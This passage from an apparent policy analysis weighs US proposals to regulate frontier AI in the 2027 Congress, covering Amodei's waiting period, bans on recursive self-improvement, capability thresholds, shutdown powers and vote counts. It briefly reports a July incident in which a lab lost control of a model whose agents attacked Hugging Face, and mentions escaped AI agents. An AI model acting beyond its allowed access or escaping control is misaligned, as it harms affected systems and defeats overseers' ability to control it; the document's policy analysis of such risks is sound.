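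The case for a ban also depends on the assumption that an unchecked model could do enormous harm. Amodei thinks good choices by developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The July attack showed that a lab can lose control of a model, but it did limited damage and is poor evidence about human extinction. A more modest worry is that a model that helps build its successor could pass on a flaw nobody has noticed, which justifies checking each generation even for someone who doubts the worst predictions.

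Finally, the case for a ban assumes that it would work better than a narrower rule. This premise is the weakest, because a law could require checks between generations of AI systems while still allowing AI to help with research.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed a temporary limit on recursive self-improvement on 30 November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under the rule, a much more capable new model could not help develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend that period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

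The comparison is good because the rule would have little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if it sped up. A 90-day wait would limit a cycle in which each model helps build the next to about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though Freedom Bunker's headline says the company halted the model. In a footnote reported by Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei explains that smaller-scale work is continuing and will recover some of the lost time. The company pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan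 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and he presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

His legislative proposals go beyond the wait and would let regulators block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a power to block dangerous deployments. Covering training and internal use is an improvement, because a self-improving system would improve itself before anyone released it.

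Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest, and that large labs would end up writing the rules. The fixed wait is fairly safe from this because it would apply equally to every frontier lab. The power to extend the wait is easier to abuse, so a law should require published reasons for any extension and allow a quick appeal.

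### The Sanders and Khanna bans

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed doing both in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

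Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But the permanent ban depends on what a system can do, not how it was built. A lab could automate all of its research without violating that ban until the resulting system was too capable. The pause comes closer to targeting recursive self-improvement, because the sponsors want it to halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". That wording raises the definition problem again, since it is unclear whether a coding assistant works instead of humans or alongside them.

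The superintelligence definition is also hard to apply. The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026) quotes wording that covers a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human capabilities. Developers would have to guess what other people could turn their models into, and the penalty for guessing wrong would be prison.

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would ban self-improving AI only until federal safeguards exist. A temporary ban is easier to defend while the facts are uncertain, but the law would need to specify who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

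### Limits based on ability

Congress could regulate the result of the research, which would avoid the question of who did it. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field will agree to them. Amodei also favours capability thresholds and wants a qualified agency to set them, but gives no values.

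A limit on loss would work the same way however much of the research AI had done. But loss was almost the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, even though reasoning training had made the models far more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the later stage of training. Labs also use different test data, so a regulator would need a common set that no company had trained on. Loss could be one trigger for a closer look, but it shouldn't be the only one.

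### Power to shut a system down

Two House bills would let the government step in during an emergency, one through the Homeland Security Department and the other, the FRONTIER Act, through the commerce secretary.

Any serious law needs a power like this, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after its agents had finished attacking Hugging Face. If models were improving every few weeks, the government would need live reports from the labs and its own staff ready to act on them overnight.

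| Legal form | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | A system's overall ability | Hard to say when a system qualifies |
| Pause | Advanced or self-improving AI, until federal rules exist | Could last for years |
| Human approval | The start of a large training run | Approval can become a formality |
| Waiting period | A much more capable new model | Labs can advance in small steps |
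| Capability threshold | A test score or loss figure | The measure may miss important abilities |
| Shutdown power | An emergency | Someone has to notice in time |

### What could an inspector see?

An inspector outside a data center could see that a company was using a lot of electricity, but not whether a person or an AI had designed the training run. There is much more evidence inside the company. METR looked at code contributions, spending on AI agents, training compute and internal documents about autonomous research. An inspector with the same access could check which model worked on which project and who approved it.

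These records suit some rules better than others. The logs can establish whether a model worked on its successor within 90 days, but not whether AI did most of the research, as METR's wide range shows.

If AI agents proposed 500 experiments a day and one person had to approve them all in eight hours, each would get less than a minute of review. The law should therefore require human approval only for large training runs and for giving a new model access to research systems, and it should make a named executive responsible for each decision.

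A company could still relabel the work, most obviously as safety research, since a tool that finds errors in training code makes training both safer and faster. It could also have a new model write training data for a customer product, then reuse the data for its next frontier model. Or it could avoid meeting the "much more capable" standard by improving in small steps, since ten gains of 5% compound to about 63%.

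Congress could deal with most of this by measuring improvements from a fixed baseline, covering training data as well as code, and requiring labs to log exempt safety work. Employees would know about the relabelling before any inspector did, so protecting those who talk to evaluators matters here too.

### Competition with China

Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it held back all American progress. In practice the loss would be smaller, because older models could keep helping with research in the meantime, but a long pause could use up the whole lead.

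Voluntary restraint has a similar problem at home. Google kept releasing new models while Anthropic was delaying its next one. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A law would at least bind all American labs equally.

Amodei would pair the rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centers. Sanders and Casar would also seek international agreements, as Van Hollen did when he urged talks with China in September. An agreement would be hard to verify, because even an inspector inside an American lab would need detailed logs, and China is unlikely to hand over its own.

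Moving fast doesn't guarantee a lead, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once. Anthropic used part of its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If other labs have similar problems, spending a few months on security could protect more of the American lead than would be lost to the delay.

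## Could these proposals become law in the Congress that begins in January 2027?

A law making DNA sellers screen every order has a good chance of passing, and so does some form of compulsory testing for frontier models. A ban on recursive self-improvement almost certainly won't pass. Democrats will control both chambers, but they won't have the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, which a minority can use to block most bills. They will be even further from the number needed to override a veto. President Trump will be in office throughout this Congress, so an AI law will need either his acquiescence or many Republicans willing to vote against him.

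### Schumer keeps the leadership

On 1 December Senate Democrats elected Chuck Schumer majority leader over Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen therefore won't decide which bills reach the Senate floor. Two of the 56 Democrats didn't vote and four spoiled their ballots, Common Dreams reports.

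The leadership vote is poor evidence of what senators think about AI. Schumer and Van Hollen agree on most issues, and some senators cared more about having a younger messenger or better chances of promotion, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Two days before the vote, Van Hollen said he didn't expect "a big disagreement on the first hundred days" but thought the clear differences would come in "the next 631 days", the rest of the two-year Congress, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). If his remark also covered AI, his defeat may not have ruled out his goal of passing basic safety measures in the first 100 days.

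Schumer's spokeswoman, Allison Biasotti, said Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were working on comprehensive legislation covering risks to national security, workers and consumers. The Associated Press reported that Schumer is preparing it with the incoming committee heads. Biasotti didn't mention outside evaluation, liability or recursive self-improvement in her statement.

Schumer's record gives some reason for doubt. In 2023, when he was last majority leader, he set up a bipartisan working group and brought technology executives to the Capitol for a series of closed forums. The group's 2024 roadmap recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and putting safeguards around it. Congress passed no broad AI safety law, so Hickenlooper understated the problem when he said in November that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything". Schumer doesn't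 deserve all the blame, because Republicans controlled the House at the time.

AI bills will also compete with other priorities for Congress's time. House Democrats are planning a 100-day agenda focused on the cost of living and oversight of the Trump administration, with early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

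### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They reached 260 of the 435 House seats on 3 December, when a recount confirmed their win in a Minnesota district, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans are favoured to win the two remaining seats, in Louisiana runoffs on 12 December, which would leave the House divided 260 to 175.

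| Task | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House and veto figures assume that every member votes. An override requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so absences would slightly lower the number of votes needed.

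A veto would be harder to override in the Senate, where Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of Republicans, than in the House, where they would need only about a sixth. Republicans have rarely helped override Trump's vetoes. In his first term, Congress overrode one of ten.

Democratic unity is also far from certain. Democrats want guardrails but disagree about licensing, liability and taxation, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, and their ideas range from technical standards to a federal charter like those banks have. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development on "Day 1". Several of the new Democratic senators come from Republican-leaning states and may want something milder. If three of them opposed a bill, Schumer would need seven Republican votes to end a filibuster.

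### Would new Senate rules help?

The rules package from Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines, which Van Hollen has endorsed, would help bipartisan AI bills more than its two-thirds route alone would. It would also let bipartisan bills that have cleared committee pass by a simple majority, according to Krakoff (2026) in *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”*, the press release from Merkley's office. Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026) describes the eligible bills as "robustly bipartisan". The effect on AI bills would depend heavily on how many Republicans that requires. If two or three were enough, an evaluation bill could pass without 60 votes.

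Other bills would still need 60 votes before final passage, but senators would no longer need 60 votes to take up a bill or amend it. Opponents would therefore have fewer chances to delay.

The package probably won't pass soon. Roll Call made the same prediction in October, and the package's only Republican sponsor, Daines, retires in January. Merkley has since annoyed colleagues whose votes he needs by blocking a vote on an amendment to a bill on permits, according to Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026). The website Legislative Procedure also reasonably objects that the package would limit debate and make it harder for individual senators to offer amendments, shifting power to a smaller group.

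Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes. Senate majorities of both parties have declined to, partly because the filibuster lets them blame the minority when bills they don't really want fail, as Matt Glassman of Georgetown University explains in The Spokesman-Review's *‘Déjà vu all over again’*.

Abolishing the filibuster would do very little for AI legislation while Trump is president. A bill he opposes would need 67 senators to override his veto anyway, and a bill he supports could probably attract four Republicans. Merkley and Daines's two-thirds route is therefore more useful than it looks, because a bill that passes with 67 votes already has enough Senate support to override a veto.

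### What would Trump sign?

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 don't show a clear position on AI guardrails. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on "negative forces", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports that he wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later he signed the accord with the six companies.

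Trump was more open to guardrails after the election. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and was willing to work with Democrats on them, provided they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), published on 9 November.

Ten days later Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "robust regulation", which would count against Van Hollen's proposals. But Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) both quote him as opposing "globalist regulation". Rejecting international rules leaves room for American ones, but he reduced that room by adding "or anything to control or stifle SI" ("SI"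 is his term for AI). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Trump's most consistent objection is to falling behind China, so he would probably veto a long pause. A bill that put the September accord into law would be much harder for him to reject, because he signed the accord and it mentions possible legislation. He could also let such a bill become law without his signature by taking no action for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

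He may still veto bills for reasons unrelated to their contents. He has threatened to be "Mr. Veto", according to Common Dreams, and said in November that working with Schumer would be "very hard". After the leadership vote, he said Schumer "deserves it".

### Four Republicans, or eleven

Some AI safety bill could feasibly win the support of four Republican senators. Josh Hawley, John Thune, Ted Cruz, Ted Budd and Jim Banks have each proposed or discussed a measure on AI risks. Cruz said on 20 November that he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", WFTV reports.

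But these senators don't all support the same bill. Hawley wants developers to face lawsuits and even prison, while Banks asked only for voluntary tests. Cruz blocked Mark Warner's risk management bill in September. Cruz's phrase "catastrophic risk" would cover an AI-assisted pandemic but might exclude the July attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage.

Eleven Republican senators would be harder to win over. Thune and Cruz might support a bill the White House had quietly accepted, but a public fight with Trump would deter most Republicans.

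In the House, Republican votes would matter mainly to override a veto. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" in September, though he shares Trump's worry about China, according to AP. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members and a Republican co-chair, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Lau and colleagues report. But the caucus might not have 30 members, the number of Republican votes an override would need, and many of its members are Democrats.

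### Who would write the bill?

Committees write most legislation, and their chairs largely decide which bills get a vote. Maria Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee and Sheldon Whitehouse the Judiciary Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). That should help Van Hollen, because Cantwell's framework already includes outside evaluation and Whitehouse joined Van Hollen's investigation of data centers. Liability bills would probably go to Whitehouse's committee, but Dick Durbin, one of their main Democratic sponsors, is retiring, so Hawley will need a new partner for the AI LEAD Act.

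In the House, Zoe Lofgren of California is in line to lead the Science Committee. She lists AI among her priorities but told FedScoop that politicisation could make it harder to legislate on (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

These chairs have an obvious reason to dislike the select or joint committee on AI that Hickenlooper and Van Hollen want, because it would take work away from them. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, told the Associated Press he would "want to see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders didn't endorse the idea either. Cruz, the current Commerce chairman, said that moving the subject out of existing committees "makes no sense". Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, did not rule out a House panel, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against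 one.

A new committee would help if it could write bills. From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send legislation to both chambers and whose members learned a technical subject. Many select and joint committees can only investigate and recommend. An AI committee with only those powers would spend months hiring staff, and its findings would then go to the committee chairs who had opposed it.

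Congress can require outside evaluation without creating a new committee, since Cantwell can start work on that in January. The committee matters more for recursive self-improvement, because Van Hollen left the question of a ban to the committee in his letter. If Congress never creates it, he will have to introduce his own bill or persuade an existing committee chair to take up the question.

### State laws as the bargaining point

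Trump and the AI companies are most likely to accept federal rules if they include preemption, which means that federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025). Companies would also prefer one set of rules. Republicans have not managed to pass broad preemption with control of both chambers, so they will now need Democratic votes for it.

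Most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. For example, if a federal law gave companies seven days to report an escaped AI agent, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If the federal law instead fully preempted state laws, companies would have seven days everywhere. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, which would give companies little relief because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

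Not every Democrat takes this view. In December 2025 Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey said he would support a moratorium on state AI laws if states could still regulate things like harms to children, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. Gottheimer co-chairs the commission that Jeffries set up to write the party's AI framework.

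Delay strengthens the Democrats' position in this negotiation. They won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, so more states are likely to regulate AI. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want a federal one. Nat Purser, the audit advocate, told the Associated Press that state laws are one reason she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". But AI models will keep improving while Congress bargains.

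A fair trade would override only the state frontier safety laws, in return for mandatory evaluation and a federal power to stop a dangerous model. States would keep their laws on children, consumer fraud and data centers, and victims would keep the right to sue under state law. Democrats would be foolish to give up the state laws for a federal law without enforcement, because the California and New York laws at least impose fines.

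### Companies and campaigners

Some of the largest AI companies now ask for regulation. Amodei wrote on 12 September that the most effective way to pace development was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed his plan to slow development.

Political spending suggests that the industry is less united. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), had $100 million to back the AI industry's preferred candidates. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, it spent more than $8 million in a House primary to oppose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Other legislators who write safety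 laws might reasonably expect well-funded opposition too, though Brockman's donations don't prove that OpenAI opposes every such law.

Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to appoint committee chairs who would support binding rules, reject preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. If Democratic leaders refused any preemption of stronger state laws, they would have very little to offer Trump.

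Some in business also support similar rules. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. These proposals are close to Van Hollen's, except that his also include a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### What voters want

Polls suggest that voters want Congress to act, but they are a poor guide to which law it should pass. In an AP-NORC survey from September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Those respondents might want a pause, better tests or just help for people who lose their jobs.

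In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The Republican figure may matter more to Van Hollen, because Republican senators will notice if two in five of their voters care. But the question combined AI with data centers, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons. The figures also don't show how many of these voters wanted stricter rules.

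About eight in ten Americans are concerned about the security threats from unchecked AI, and large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans favour more regulation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026). However, "more regulation" is easy to support in a survey. News reports of these polls don't give sample sizes or the full questions, so small differences between the polls can't be interpreted. The broad finding is probably right because it recurs across surveys and parties.

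### Which demands could pass?

| Van Hollen's demand | Republican support so far | Main obstacle | Chance of becoming law by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action on bioweapons, through DNA screening | Bipartisan bills in both chambers | Floor time | Good |
| Outside evaluation | Thune and Cruz in talks; Obernolte on the original FRONTIER Act | Power to block a model; state laws | Fair |
| Action on cyberattacks, through duties on essential services | Some interest in practical measures | Cost to operators | Fair |
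| Liability, and penalties for risk | Hawley | Industry opposition; Trump's preference for voluntary rules | Low, except for narrow bills |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Very little | Competition with China; Trump's veto | Very low |

These are rough judgements, and a serious accident could change any of them quickly.

Outside evaluation has wider support than any other demand Van Hollen spelled out. The companies have accepted it voluntarily, Cantwell wants it, and Republicans are negotiating over it. Support for letting the government act on a bad result is much narrower, so Congress could easily pass a law like Warner's, which leaves the release decision to the company.

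DNA screening is even less controversial. If Van Hollen wants an early success on bioweapons, he could sponsor a merged screening bill in January.

The ban on recursive self-improvement has the least support. Sanders, Greg Casar and Ro Khanna want versions of it, but Amodei calls a pause infeasible and Trump would see one as helping China. Congress is more likely to agree on disclosure and audits of the labs' automated research, which Trahan is adding to her bill. Congress would then at least know how close the labs are to the recursive self-improvement that Van Hollen fears.

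### Bills that Trump can't easily veto

The National Law Review suggests attaching AI measures to legislation that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or government funding bills. A president who vetoed one of these over an AI provision would also hold up military programmes or risk a shutdown. Congress overrode only one of Trump's vetoes in his first term, which was of a defence bill, and 81 senators voted to override it.

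Some of Van Hollen's agenda would fit into larger bills. Warner's proposal to have the National Security Agency test models could plausibly go into a defence bill, and Van Hollen could seek money for government evaluators through the Appropriations Committee. A general liability law would be harder to add to one of these bills.

This route is slow, though. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, and the government's financial year ends on 30 September, but Van Hollen's 100 days run out in mid-April. Anything he wants passed by then will probably need to be a separate bill with at least four Republican votes.

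One of his requests, tighter controls on chip exports, could become law sooner. Members of both parties want to add them to the defence bill that the outgoing Congress is finishing, and Johnson and Jeffries support the idea. Momentum grew in November, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Little else changed in the first days after the leadership vote. Sanders told the Senate that continuing to build such AI was "insane", and a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development. On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. Coverage that week mentioned no bill from Van Hollen.

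The new Congress will have early evidence of whether the White House's voluntary rules work. The six companies are supposed to have outside auditors by 31 December, three days before it meets. If some miss the deadline, Cantwell can call their executives to a hearing and ask why Congress should keep relying on voluntary commitments.
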